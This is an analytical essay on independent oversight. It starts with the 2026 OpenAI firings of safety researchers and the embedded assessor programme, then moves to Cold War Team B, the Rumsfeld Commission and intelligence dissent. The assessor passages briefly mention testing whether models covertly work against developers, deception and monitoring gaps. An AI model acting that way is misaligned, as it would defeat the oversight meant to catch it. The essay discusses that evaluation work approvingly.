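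OpenAI said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) notes that the company did not link the firings to the Hugging Face incident or to communication with METR.

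Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job. He said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He received no further details.

Wang gave a very different reason, saying OpenAI told her that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she asked its IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT never finished removing it.

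Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He said he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

The four-page letter, published on 8 October, went to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. The three denied leaking to *The Information*, a news site that had published an article on 1 September about concerns over monitoring Astra. They also denied any foul play in their contact with METR. They wrote that communications about their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak up. They worried that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors much less access. They asked the company to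 preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to embed outside assessors and protect its open culture.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the policies it says the three broke, the information involved or who received it. It is also unclear whether all three did the same thing. Wang's account concerns an executive's email and Korbak's concerns an outside evaluator, so a single statement about "sensitive information" may cover several unrelated complaints. The company may have good reasons for saying little, such as employment law, privacy or the need to protect the information. The accounts conflict on why the three were dismissed, and nobody outside the company has seen enough evidence to resolve the conflict.

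Koch (2026), who has worked in a frontier lab and helped AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings expose the risks of self-policing. The public evidence supports a narrower version of this complaint, because OpenAI investigated the researchers, decided they were guilty and announced the result without letting anyone independent confirm it. The evidence does not establish that OpenAI retaliated against anyone.

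### Why unclear rules discourage contact with evaluators

Even if OpenAI was right about all three, employees could still draw the wrong lesson from the dismissals, because they don't know what their colleagues did wrong. If OpenAI had said that someone sent model code to a private address, the others would avoid doing that. When they hear only that someone mishandled sensitive information while working with outsiders, the easiest way to stay safe is to tell outsiders less.

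The risk is greatest for the person whose job is to answer an evaluator's questions. If, for illustration, each answer had a 1% chance of later counting as a violation, the chance of at least one violation after 50 answers would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. An employee who thinks the odds are close to that will ask a lawyer about every answer or send only documents that managers have already approved.

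An evaluator might not notice that staff are withholding information, because an engineer can do so by not mentioning a better dataset. Wijk and colleagues' report improved greatly between the first and third visits partly because OpenAI's staff explained how they had selected the evidence and then provided more. If the staff had been more cautious, the final report might have relied on the original 285 transcripts.

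Employees also lose more from a mistake than they gain from being helpful. An employee who gives an evaluator a useful fact may be thanked in the acknowledgements, but can be fired for giving away a secret and may then find it harder to get another job.

Labs need to punish real leaks. A lab that could not discipline an employee for passing secrets to an evaluator would probably stop inviting evaluators. Labs should make the limits clear in advance. Before an assessment starts, the lab could give its staff a written list of what they may discuss and name someone who can rule on doubtful cases within a day. It could also promise not to punish good-faith answers that stay within those rules. If it later dismissed someone for breaking them, it could name the rule without revealing the secret.

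### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Even before the dismissals, on 12 September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" inside OpenAI, after a similar pledge from Anthropic. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported ten days later that OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle was that the company should have time to fix findings before publication. This makes good sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but less sense for a finding that the company has underestimated a risk, especially if people are already using the model.

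OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The researchers' fear that OpenAI would stop working with METR had therefore not come true. METR had recently finished a stress test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR also kept its access to other labs, and on 5 November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development.

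The agreements give the outsiders different jobs:

| Assessor | Main task | Announced terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets priorities within that run; a further test of monitoring has preliminary agreement |
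| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What is happening inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |

METR's new scope is better than the one it had in the summer. METR can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and it chooses what to investigate within the training run. But OpenAI chose the run, and METR cannot investigate problems elsewhere in the company. Goodfire's project is less of an external challenge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the project looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the extra help.

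Apollo, which tests models for scheming, also has stronger publication rights than the Hugging Face investigators had. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work as an essential part of the deal.

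The rules on talking to employees are much stricter. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance, and if anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

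If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This requirement is reasonable because it prevents rumours from being published as findings. But asking OpenAI would also reveal that someone had raised the subject, which could expose the engineer. The rules are clearer than the ones Korbak describes, but an employee with bad news might still keep quiet.

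Outside critics thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said conversations with staff matter because they "help you find your blind spots". Korbak called the promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reported OpenAI's reply that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The company added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

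Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with choosing capable assessors when nobody was forcing it to, and finds it plausible that the company is meeting its commitments under the White House accord, as it claims. But he says the programme does not meet Altman's earlier pledge, which the announcement did not mention. Full employee access would be harder to secure, since a company's message archive contains customer data and trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety. OpenAI could start by letting assessors search messages about the training run or monitoring system they are studying, on OpenAI's computers, with every search logged.

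## The 1976 Team B exercise and how its conclusion was built in

In 1976, critics of US intelligence helped choose the outsiders who reviewed it, whereas OpenAI itself chose the outsiders it now allows to assess its models. Three panels of outside experts reviewed the evidence that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) held on Soviet nuclear forces. Two worked on technical questions and caused little controversy. The third studied what Soviet leaders wanted, and concluded that US intelligence had underestimated the threat for more than a decade. Each panel was officially a "B Team", but the name "Team B" came to refer to the third.

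Team B's admirers think it corrected a serious mistake. Its critics think it was a case of capture, in which people with a stake in a review's result control the review, whether they belong to the reviewed body or oppose it. Both views are partly right. Team B correctly identified several past errors, but its organisers had given it a one-sided question, and its forecasts did badly.

### The dispute over Soviet forces

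A National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) is the US intelligence agencies' formal joint judgment on a major question. They wrote one every year on Soviet forces for a nuclear war with the United States. The CIA worked on it with the State Department, the Defense Department and the armed services, any of which could record a dissent.

Some of these estimates had been much too low. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) pointed out that in 1964 the drafters saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the number of American intercontinental missiles. By 1968 they expected it to pass that number soon.

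The subject was also politically charged. Critical accounts of the episode by Anne Cahn, who sued the CIA to get the Team B papers released, and the historian John Prados appear in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Evaluation of the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Triad* (1994). Cahn describes how President Gerald Ford defended détente, the policy of easing tensions with Moscow, against conservatives in both parties. In March 1976, after Ronald Reagan nearly beat him in a primary election, Ford announced he would stop using the word "détente".

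The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a White House oversight board whose members included the physicist Edward Teller and the future secretary of state George Shultz, pressed for a review. In August 1975 its chairman, Admiral George Anderson, wrote to Ford that the previous year's estimate was "seriously misleading" and conveyed a false sense of complacency. The board wanted a competitive analysis, in which a second team independently judges the same evidence and someone compares the results.

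William Colby, the CIA's director, resisted the proposal. His reply to Ford, which his deputy circulated to the other agencies (Carver, 1975, in *DCI Comments on NSC Staff and PFIAB Proposals*), shows that the first plan covered only two technical questions, the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the Soviet Union's ability to find American submarines. Colby doubted that a temporary group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies. He thought it could produce a sharply drawn set of scenarios, but that intelligence officers also had to say how likely each unpleasant possibility was. He added that the heads of the agencies had just spent a day on the latest estimate, including adversarial debate on both questions.

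The agency heads unanimously endorsed Colby's letter, which is weak evidence that he was right, because the board was criticising their work. But Colby had identified a real danger. People asked to find threats that an estimate missed may describe what an enemy could do and give too little thought to what it probably will do.

Colby persuaded the board to read the new estimate first. The board read it and found weaknesses in that one too. A committee of three members, Teller, Robert Galvin and John Foster, prepared a report, and in April 1976 the board repeated its request.

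George Bush, the future president, had by then replaced Colby. Cahn reports that Bush's top analysts advised against the experiment, but that he checked with the White House and got its approval. According to the source notes in the State Department's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, a CIA official, George Carver, drafted the letter setting out the ground rules for the board to sign and send back. On 26 May Bush wrote "let her fly!!" on Carver's request for permission. The board wanted the exercise, but the CIA helped write its terms and could have asked for better ones.

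### How the three panels worked

The final plan had panels on missile accuracy, air defence and Soviet objectives. It replaced the question about submarines with a much broader one about intentions. Experts who disagree about a missile's accuracy can at least argue over test data, but the panel on objectives had to use speeches, military textbooks and weapons purchases to infer what a small group of secretive men wanted.

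The main official account of the procedure is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). Bush's representatives made the arrangements and were supposed to monitor the work. Members of the advisory board, who had already decided that the estimates were too optimistic, took an active part in choosing the panels that would check them.

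The two sides started from unequal positions. The agencies had begun the 1976 estimate before the panels existed, and it covered far more than the panels' three questions. The "A Team" was just the analysts writing that estimate, and they disagreed among themselves. Each panel could concentrate on one subject and look for mistakes.

Team B first met on 18 August, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976). Its members had twelve weeks at most to study a huge amount of secret material and write a draft. They heard briefings from intelligence officials, including the head of Air Force intelligence, George Keegan, who regularly dissented from the estimates. They still did not see everything, and Team B noted that the Navy strictly controlled much of the evidence about submarine detection.

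The panels and the analysts wrote separately, with only occasional contact, exchanged drafts in October, and then met formally three times. The technical panels had real give-and-take with the analysts, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence thought these panels clearly made a constructive contribution.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led Team B. Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, was a member, and Paul Nitze, a veteran official, was an adviser. The agencies sent relatively junior specialists to debate the team at the meeting on Soviet objectives. Prados quotes an official who called the meeting "an absolute disaster for the CIA".

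That result is weak evidence that Team B was right. A confident former general can beat a 30-year-old analyst in a debate even when the analyst is right, especially if the analyst has to defend a cautious forecast and the general only has to attack it. The CIA could have sent its most senior people, or asked both sides to exchange written answers that others could check.

Details soon leaked to the *Boston Globe*, which published a story on 20 October, two days after Team B and the CIA's analysts first met. Cahn says at least one member of Team B was a source. Bush was furious, according to the board's new chairman, Leo Cherne. But Cahn says that after Ford lost the election, Bush agreed to meet a *New York Times* reporter, and the newspaper put Team B at the top of its front page on 26 December. The Senate committee could not establish who was responsible for the leaks. It recorded that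 both Bush and Cherne had ordered people not to talk, which is hard to reconcile with Cahn's account of Bush's part.

### What Team B was asked, and how it argued

Team B described its mandate as determining whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates suggested. If so, it also had to explain why the estimates were unsatisfactory, but nobody asked it to consider whether they might exaggerate the threat.

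Team B openly said in its report that the organisers had "deliberately selected" experienced analysts known to take a more sombre view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. It said its members had nevertheless tried hard to be objective. They may well have been sincere, but people who already share a view tend to find the same arguments persuasive.

A defence of the exercise published by the National Institute for Public Policy in 2025 credits Team B with exposing bad habits that persist in American intelligence. It reprints the mandate and the assurance about objectivity but cuts the sentence between them, which describes how the organisers picked the members and so explains why the assurance was necessary.

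A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the selection of panel members matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the official estimate is too low. If a mixed panel calls the estimate too low in 70% of the cases where it is and 20% of the cases where it isn't, that verdict raises the chance to 60%. If a panel of known pessimists does so in 98% and 85% of those cases, the same verdict raises the chance only to about 33%. A verdict everybody could have predicted is therefore very weak evidence, though such a panel can still be useful if readers examine its reasons and ignore its conclusion.

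Team B's best argument was about method. American satellites and listening posts produced excellent evidence on what weapons the Soviet Union had, but little on why it wanted them. Team B thought analysts filled this gap by mirror-imaging, or assuming that an adversary thinks as they do. Americans mostly saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a way to deter it, so analysts wrote the estimates as if Soviet leaders agreed. Team B argued that Soviet military writing described nuclear war as something a country could fight and win.

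This was a fair criticism, and the Senate committee also thought the 1976 estimate's discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful. An analyst who doesn't state an assumption about the enemy's aims will probably still use one, and colleagues can't challenge it if they don't know what it is.

But Team B's own assumptions were just as hard to test. It agreed that Soviet leaders had generally been cautious and had backed away from confrontations with the United States. It attributed this to military weakness and predicted that they would become bolder as they grew stronger. On that view, even cautious behaviour fitted with aggressive aims, because it showed that the leaders were waiting. The British historian Michael Howard compared reading Soviet intentions to reading an ink blot, because the answer reveals more about the analyst than about the Soviet Union.

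Some of the evidence was also weak. Team B cited an eighteenth-century Russian field marshal's "science of conquest" as the ideal of Soviet military thought. Cahn reports that Raymond Garthoff, a specialist on Soviet policy, corrected this, saying the phrase means the science of winning. Most armies aim to win, so the phrase is little evidence that the Soviets sought conquest.

### The Senate committee's findings and the three senators who wrote separately

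The committee interviewed people on both sides, read the original documents and reviewed the estimates back to 1959. It supported outside review in principle and thought Team B had made some valid criticisms, particularly on technical points. But it concluded that the objectives panel represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and that the panel's composition had predetermined the outcome.

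It also found that Team B had not done the job it was given. The board and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. It spent much of its effort on criticising much earlier ones, and added an annex on the estimates from 1962 to 1975. The committee called the monitoring of Team B's procedures fairly loose. (Team B defended its history lesson by saying that some flaws had persisted through several changes of drafters, and that nobody could see this without going back.)

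The committee blamed the agencies for sending junior staff to the debate, and said the exercise had wrongly cast them as "doves". It criticised both the official estimate and Team B's report for focusing on military hardware and largely ignoring the rest of the world. It recommended more outside reviews, with broadly representative panels and stricter supervision by whoever commissions them. It also wanted estimates to state disagreements openly, with the assumptions and evidence behind each view.

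Three senators added statements of their own. Gary Hart, a Democrat, thought the committee had been too kind. He called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker, and argued that board members had called the estimates deficient because they disliked the conclusions. He pointed out that the estimating process already had room for dissent, and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than either the CIA or the State Department. He thought Team B had intimidated people who held balanced opinions.

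Hart's case is strong on the board's motives, because its members had made their opinion clear before proposing the experiment. His case is weaker on the existing process. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, replied in effect that the agencies had for years confined dissenting views to "little footnotes". A busy president could easily read the main conclusion and miss them.

Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, defended the one-sided membership. The purpose was to find out why earlier estimates had gone wrong, so in his view it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. Similarly, he argued, a 1962 review of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles that had alarmed Americans around 1960, should have used analysts who had doubted the gap. He also warned that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it biased.

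Moynihan was right that a committee of moderates can miss what a determined opponent would find. But his argument applies better to an inquiry into a past mistake than to a new forecast. People who were right about the last error may just have had a bias that happened to suit it, and they will keep that bias when conditions change. For example, sceptics of the missile gap, who had correctly seen that there were few Soviet missiles in 1960, might have been poor guides to the build-up that followed.

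Wallop made the sharpest objection to the committee, which had declined to judge whether the agencies or Team B were right about the Soviet Union. He thought nobody could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate. An estimate can be right or wrong whether or not the procedure behind it was fair. He wanted several teams, each making the best case it could from the evidence.

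Wallop was right that accuracy matters, but the committee could hardly have measured it in early 1978, because most of Team B's forecasts still had years to run. It could already judge the procedure. By the early 1990s there was enough evidence to judge many of the forecasts too.

### How accurate was Team B?

| Question | Official estimates | Team B | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile numbers in the 1960s | No wish to match the United States | The estimates had been much too low | Team B was right |
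| The Backfire bomber | Mainly for targets in Europe and China | Could reach the United States; perhaps 500 built by early 1984 | 235 in 1984 |
| Finding American missile submarines | Little potential for success within ten years | New detection systems might already be in use | In 1993, auditors called the submarines essentially invulnerable |
| Stopping ballistic missiles | Existing air-defence missiles unsuitable | Those missiles and mobile equipment could together form a significant defence | No such defence appeared |
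| Military spending | 6–8% of national output, until the CIA roughly doubled the figure in May 1976 | Civilian needs imposed no limit on strategic forces | Weapons purchases almost flat from 1976 to 1981 |

Team B argued that the Backfire could reach the United States if it refuelled in the air. This was reasonable as a claim about what the aircraft could do, and the United States planned to use a shorter-range bomber of its own in the same way. Team B also reported the evidence against an intercontinental role, including the shortage of tanker aircraft and the short missions that the bombers had flown. But part of its case was that so many Backfires and smaller bombers would be excessive for targets near the Soviet Union. With fewer than half the expected number of Backfires, that argument lost much of its force. (The forecast was of aircraft built and the later figure is of aircraft held,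 but accidents and retirements would hardly explain a gap of 265.)

Team B's reasoning on submarines was much worse. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on new ways to detect them, and Team B found it "difficult to understand" why no working system had appeared. It suggested that one might already be in use without the Americans knowing. That was possible, but the failure to find one should have made its existence seem less likely. Team B also complained that the official estimate implied a zero chance of Soviet success, although the estimate's words were "little potential".

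In 1993 Eleanor Chelimsky of the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, testified to the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs that American missile submarines were even harder to detect than people generally understood. Her office saw no current or long-term technology that would change this. Team B had at least proposed a sensible next step, a full review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality" about the outcome, though nobody had applied that standard to Team B itself.

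On missile defence, Team B again made a long chain of possibilities sound like a likely threat. Soviet air-defence missiles had some ability to hit ballistic missiles, new mobile equipment might improve it, and the combination could matter. Cahn says this never happened. The title of an October 1991 CIA report describes one Soviet missile-defence radar as "Not as Capable as Previously Believed", so the CIA had also overestimated part of the system. Team B thought the scale of Soviet research on lasers and particle beams for missile defence was hard to overestimate. A Los Alamos physicist who later toured Russian facilities for such weapons said the Americans had overestimated both the Soviets' capability and their technical understanding.

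Team B was right that the agencies had underestimated Soviet military spending by about half, but the CIA had already published its correction in May 1976, three months before Team B met, after obtaining new evidence on the Soviet budget. The agencies' count of Soviet weapons had not changed. Donald Rumsfeld, then secretary of defence, told President Ford that the United States had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, and that this made no difference to the strength of Soviet forces.

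The same weapons at twice the price meant a heavier burden on the Soviet economy. Team B took the new figure mainly as proof of how determined Soviet leaders were, and saw no sign that civilian needs would restrain them in the foreseeable future. But weapons purchases stopped growing at about the time Team B was writing. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, gave Congress the figures in 1983, so the agency also seems to have taken several years to recognise the change. Prados goes further and argues that military spending brought about the Soviet collapse, but the spending figures alone can't establish that.

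Team B's claims about Soviet intentions are harder to judge. A declassified American assessment published by the State Department lists among its "areas of agreement" that the Soviets had never accepted mutual assured destruction, the idea that each side is safe because neither could survive a nuclear war. Team B's view on this point was therefore close to one that officials accepted. Its warning that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983 was less accurate, since the Soviets did not try to exploit a nuclear advantage in those years.

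The official estimates were wrong in both directions. The missile forecasts of the 1960s were too low, and so was the forecast that the Soviet Union's medium-range bomber force would shrink to between 290 and 510 aircraft by 1970. It still had 650 in 1976. But the estimates also predicted new medium-range missiles too early. According to Prados, the intelligence agencies halved their estimate of the accuracy of the most dangerous type of Soviet missile in the mid-1980s. The earlier, mistaken figure had supported the fear of a "window of vulnerability", in which a Soviet first strike could destroy most American land-based missiles.

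This last correction complicates the praise for the technical panels. Team B cited the missile-accuracy panel to support its view that the estimates had understated Soviet progress on accuracy. If the agencies moved towards that panel's view after 1976, they may have moved partly in the wrong direction. The panel's discussions could still have been constructive, as the Senate committee found, even if they made the estimates less accurate.

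Moynihan had proposed judging each side by how well it predicted and explained events. In 1978 that test favoured Team B, because recent intelligence estimates had been too low. Over the next ten years it mostly favoured the other side, because Team B had projected the growth of the 1960s and early 1970s into a period when growth was slowing.

### Which part of the exercise failed

Two of the three panels had useful discussions with the CIA, so the idea of letting outsiders argue with secret estimates did not fail. All three had the same sponsor, and the advisory board helped choose the members of each. This suggests that the board's involvement was not enough to ruin a review by itself, and that it did more damage when the question was broad and data could not settle it. However, three panels are a small sample, and the Senate committee was judging discussions rather than measuring accuracy.

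The mandate seems the most serious fault, because it would have distorted the work of a balanced panel too. A review in the CIA's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, confirms that the study was designed to find out whether the evidence could support a more threatening view. The evidence was so ambiguous that the answer was almost certain to be yes, and the same evidence could probably have supported a less threatening view as well. An AI lab would get a similarly useless answer if it asked reviewers only whether someone could make a good case that its model was safer, or more dangerous, than the lab had said.

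The organisers could have asked the panel whether the estimate was too high, too low or about right, and how confident it was in its answer. Or they could have kept Team B as it was and appointed a second panel of people who thought the agencies exaggerated the threat, so that the agencies faced pressure from both directions instead of one. That would have kept the benefit Moynihan saw in committed opponents and been closer to the competing teams Wallop asked for.

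Selection made the problem worse, and the charge of capture is strongest here. The board's members had a public position to defend, even if they had nothing to gain financially. Nitze had a more direct interest. In March 1976 he and other opponents of détente agreed to form the Committee on the Present Danger to warn the public about the Soviet threat. It launched that November with Nitze, Pipes and another Team B member, William Van Cleave, in leading roles. A finding that the threat was moderate would have embarrassed them by contradicting their campaign.

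Better monitoring could have made Team B's work easier to check, though it could not have made the panel balanced. If Bush's representatives had held Team B to the original agreement, it would have had to write forecasts that people could compare with the official ones. Instead, it gave few figures as clear as the 500 Backfires. An overseer could also have insisted that Team B say how likely each danger was, the point Colby had raised in 1975.

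How much policymakers relied on Team B is disputed. The *New York Times* reported a view that Team B's challenge had turned the official estimate around "180 degrees", but the Senate committee rejected that view. Bush also denied that Team B had put pressure on the estimate. Prados thinks the exercise emboldened officials who already wanted a darker assessment. The final 1976 estimate was gloomy enough that the CIA recorded dissents from its own document on the Backfire, Soviet air defences and other subjects. But the 1975 estimate had already raised the possibility that Soviet leaders wanted superiority, so some of the change had begun before Team B met.

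Prados and Cahn both connect Team B to the military build-up of the 1980s. Pipes and Nitze joined the Reagan administration and brought their ideas with them. But Reagan had been attacking détente before Team B existed, and might have spent about as much on the military without it. By early 1978, as Moynihan observed, Team B's view was becoming respectable even in Washington circles that had at first rejected it.

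The clearest failure in the use of Team B's report was that people passed on its verdict without its reasons or caveats. Team B had warned that the report was flawed because twelve weeks was too short, and had said that it was not trying to assess the Soviet Union's chances of success. Newspaper readers learned that distinguished experts had seen the secret evidence and found it alarming. Pipes wanted to publish the report, but the CIA refused, and it stayed secret until 1992. Until then, few people outside the government could have known that its first pages said the organisers had chosen the authors for their sombre views.

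## Permanent challenge offices and later rival assessments

Team B's challenge was slanted, but even a sound challenge can fail if nobody acts on it. American and Israeli agencies have had both problems and have tried outside commissions, permanent offices whose job is to disagree, written dissents and last-minute reviews.

### The Rumsfeld Commission

In November 1995 a National Intelligence Estimate concluded that no country besides the major declared nuclear powers would be able to threaten the 48 contiguous states with ballistic missiles in the next 15 years. This annoyed members of Congress who wanted a national missile defence soon. According to the Arms Control Association, a panel under Robert Gates, a former CIA director, criticised parts of the estimate but found no political interference and reaffirmed its main conclusion. The defence bill that created the panel also created a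 larger commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary.

Republican leaders in Congress nominated six of Rumsfeld's nine commissioners and Democratic leaders nominated three. Congress asked them to assess "the nature and magnitude" of the missile threat, a more neutral question than Team B's. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998) describes access to data and experts from across the intelligence agencies. Richard Garwin, a physicist nominated by the Democrats, thought Rumsfeld ran the work fairly and had every member agree to every word. In *What we did* (1998), Garwin recalls that the members decided a dissenting footnote should preferably have at least two supporters, and that nobody submitted one.

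The commission unanimously concluded that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that US officials might not know about the decision for several of those years. Garwin thought the conflict with the 1995 estimate was "more apparent than real", because the agencies had forecast what countries would do, while the commission described what they could do if they tried hard and had foreign help. But the two did disagree on some points, including warning time. The agencies expected to see signs of a new long-range missile programme 7 to 15 years before deployment, which the commission thought far too optimistic.

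Events soon seemed to support the commission. Iran tested a medium-range missile a week after the report came out, and in August 1998 North Korea surprised the agencies by adding a third stage to a rocket. But Thielmann (2003), in *Rumsfeld Reprise*, pointed out that after five years none of the emerging missile states had tested a missile with even half of intercontinental range. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in 2017, so the 1995 forecast of 15 years held up well. The commission could reply that its five years began only when a country decided to build the missile, but the date of that decision is secret, which makes the commission's forecast very hard to prove wrong.

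The commission took no position on missile defence, and Garwin opposed the system then being developed. The *Wall Street Journal* nevertheless wrote that the report had strengthened the political case for missile defences. The agencies' next full estimate, in 1999, began counting a missile as a threat from its first flight test rather than from when it was ready for use. It also gave more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely. Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, saw this as giving in to Congress. But North Korea had also just surprised the agencies, so they may have made some of the change because of what they learned from that.

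### The Pentagon's analysis of Iraq and al-Qaeda

In January 2002, Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defence, asked the Pentagon's policy office, under Douglas Feith, to assess links between Iraq and al-Qaeda. Wolfowitz had served on both Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission. The Pentagon's acting inspector general, Thomas Gimble, later investigated and described the events in order at a hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Briefing on the Department of Defense Inspector General's Report* (2008).

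On 25 July 2002 an intelligence analyst on loan from the Defense Intelligence Agency to the policy office wrote a memo titled "Iraq and al Qaeda: Making the Case". A senior analyst at the agency disagreed with more than half of the memo's 26 points. The Pentagon staff turned the material into a briefing and presented it on 15 August to the CIA's director, George Tenet, who called it useful. Tenet later told investigators that he had disagreed with it and was trying to end the meeting nicely.

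Five days later, analysts and policy staff debated the evidence. The CIA made minor changes to its paper and offered to add footnotes recording the staff's disagreements. The staff declined because they thought a policy office shouldn't footnote an intelligence paper. In September they briefed White House officials without making the changes discussed at the meeting. Their slides described a "mature, symbiotic relationship" between Iraq and al-Qaeda. They listed a supposed meeting in Prague between an Iraqi intelligence officer and the lead hijacker of the 11 September attacks as a "known contact", though the intelligence agencies had been unable to verify it. On another slide, the staff alleged "fundamental problems" with how the agencies assessed such information. Nobody gave the agencies notice of the briefing or a chance to reply.

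Gimble found in 2007 that the work was lawful and that senior officials had authorised it. He still called it "inappropriate" because the office had presented some of it as intelligence and had not clearly shown where it departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith's office objected strongly. Its *Comments on a Draft of a Proposed Report* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, 2007) argued that the briefings were marked as drafts, that their senior readers obviously knew the CIA disagreed, and that the finding would discourage future challenges.

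They were right that hard questions are valuable. It was reasonable for the staff to ask how the evidence would look without the assumption that secular Iraqi officials and Islamic extremists would never cooperate. Analysts also told the Senate's 2004 inquiry that policymakers' questions had led them to information they had overlooked. But officials who know that the CIA disagrees still need to know why, and the White House heard the accusation without the rebuttal that already existed.

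The Pentagon's conclusion was also wrong. Captured documents and interrogations of Saddam Hussein and two aides "all confirmed" that his government had not cooperated directly with al-Qaeda, according to a *Washington Post* report quoted in In These Times' *Declassified DoD Report Confirms No Iraq-al Qaeda Link Before War*.

Lawrence Korb, a former Pentagon official, blames a line of hardliners running from Team B through the Rumsfeld Commission to Feith's office. In the Los Angeles Times' *It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, he argues for protecting professional analysts from such people. That protection would have helped on al-Qaeda, where the professionals were mostly right, but much less on Iraq's weapons, where most of them were wrong.

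### The State Department's dissent on Iraq's weapons

In October 2002 the agencies judged, in an estimate written in about three weeks, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), a small office with its own analysts, disagreed about the nuclear programme because it did not find the evidence compelling.

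Much of the argument was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. The CIA thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium. INR thought they were probably for artillery rockets, and the Energy Department's centrifuge experts doubted the CIA's explanation too. INR also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious", but this appeared in an annex near the back of the roughly 90-page document.

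INR had the evidence, the expertise and a guaranteed place in the estimate, yet its dissent had little effect. The public version released that month said all intelligence experts agreed that Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. It mentioned a disagreement about the tubes but did not name INR or include its broader objection. A White House official said in 2003 that President Bush and his national security adviser had not read the footnotes. Even Secretary of State Colin Powell, who oversaw INR, cited the tubes as evidence in his speech to the United Nations, though he acknowledged the dispute and left out the uranium claim.

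After the invasion, the Senate Intelligence Committee (2006) compared the estimate with what investigators had found in Iraq. The findings supported INR on the nuclear programme, but INR had accepted the mistaken judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A right to dissent can't help when everybody makes the same error, so an agency may also need someone whose job is to disagree.

### The CIA's long road to the Red Cell

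William Colby, the CIA director who later resisted Team B, had wanted to create a permanent post for a devil's advocate after the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973 took American intelligence by surprise. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973* (Marchio, 2023) describes how the proposal failed. Colby's staff interviewed intelligence managers, and most opposed it. Some thought that anyone playing the part would take increasingly extreme positions, since everyone would know it was an act. One asked what a policymaker was supposed to do with a contrary paper that the agencies did not believe.

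The staff noticed that the managers most readily accepted the options least likely to have a real impact. In February 1975 they offered Colby a compromise: appointing a senior officer as devil's advocate, mainly for papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby ever decided on it.

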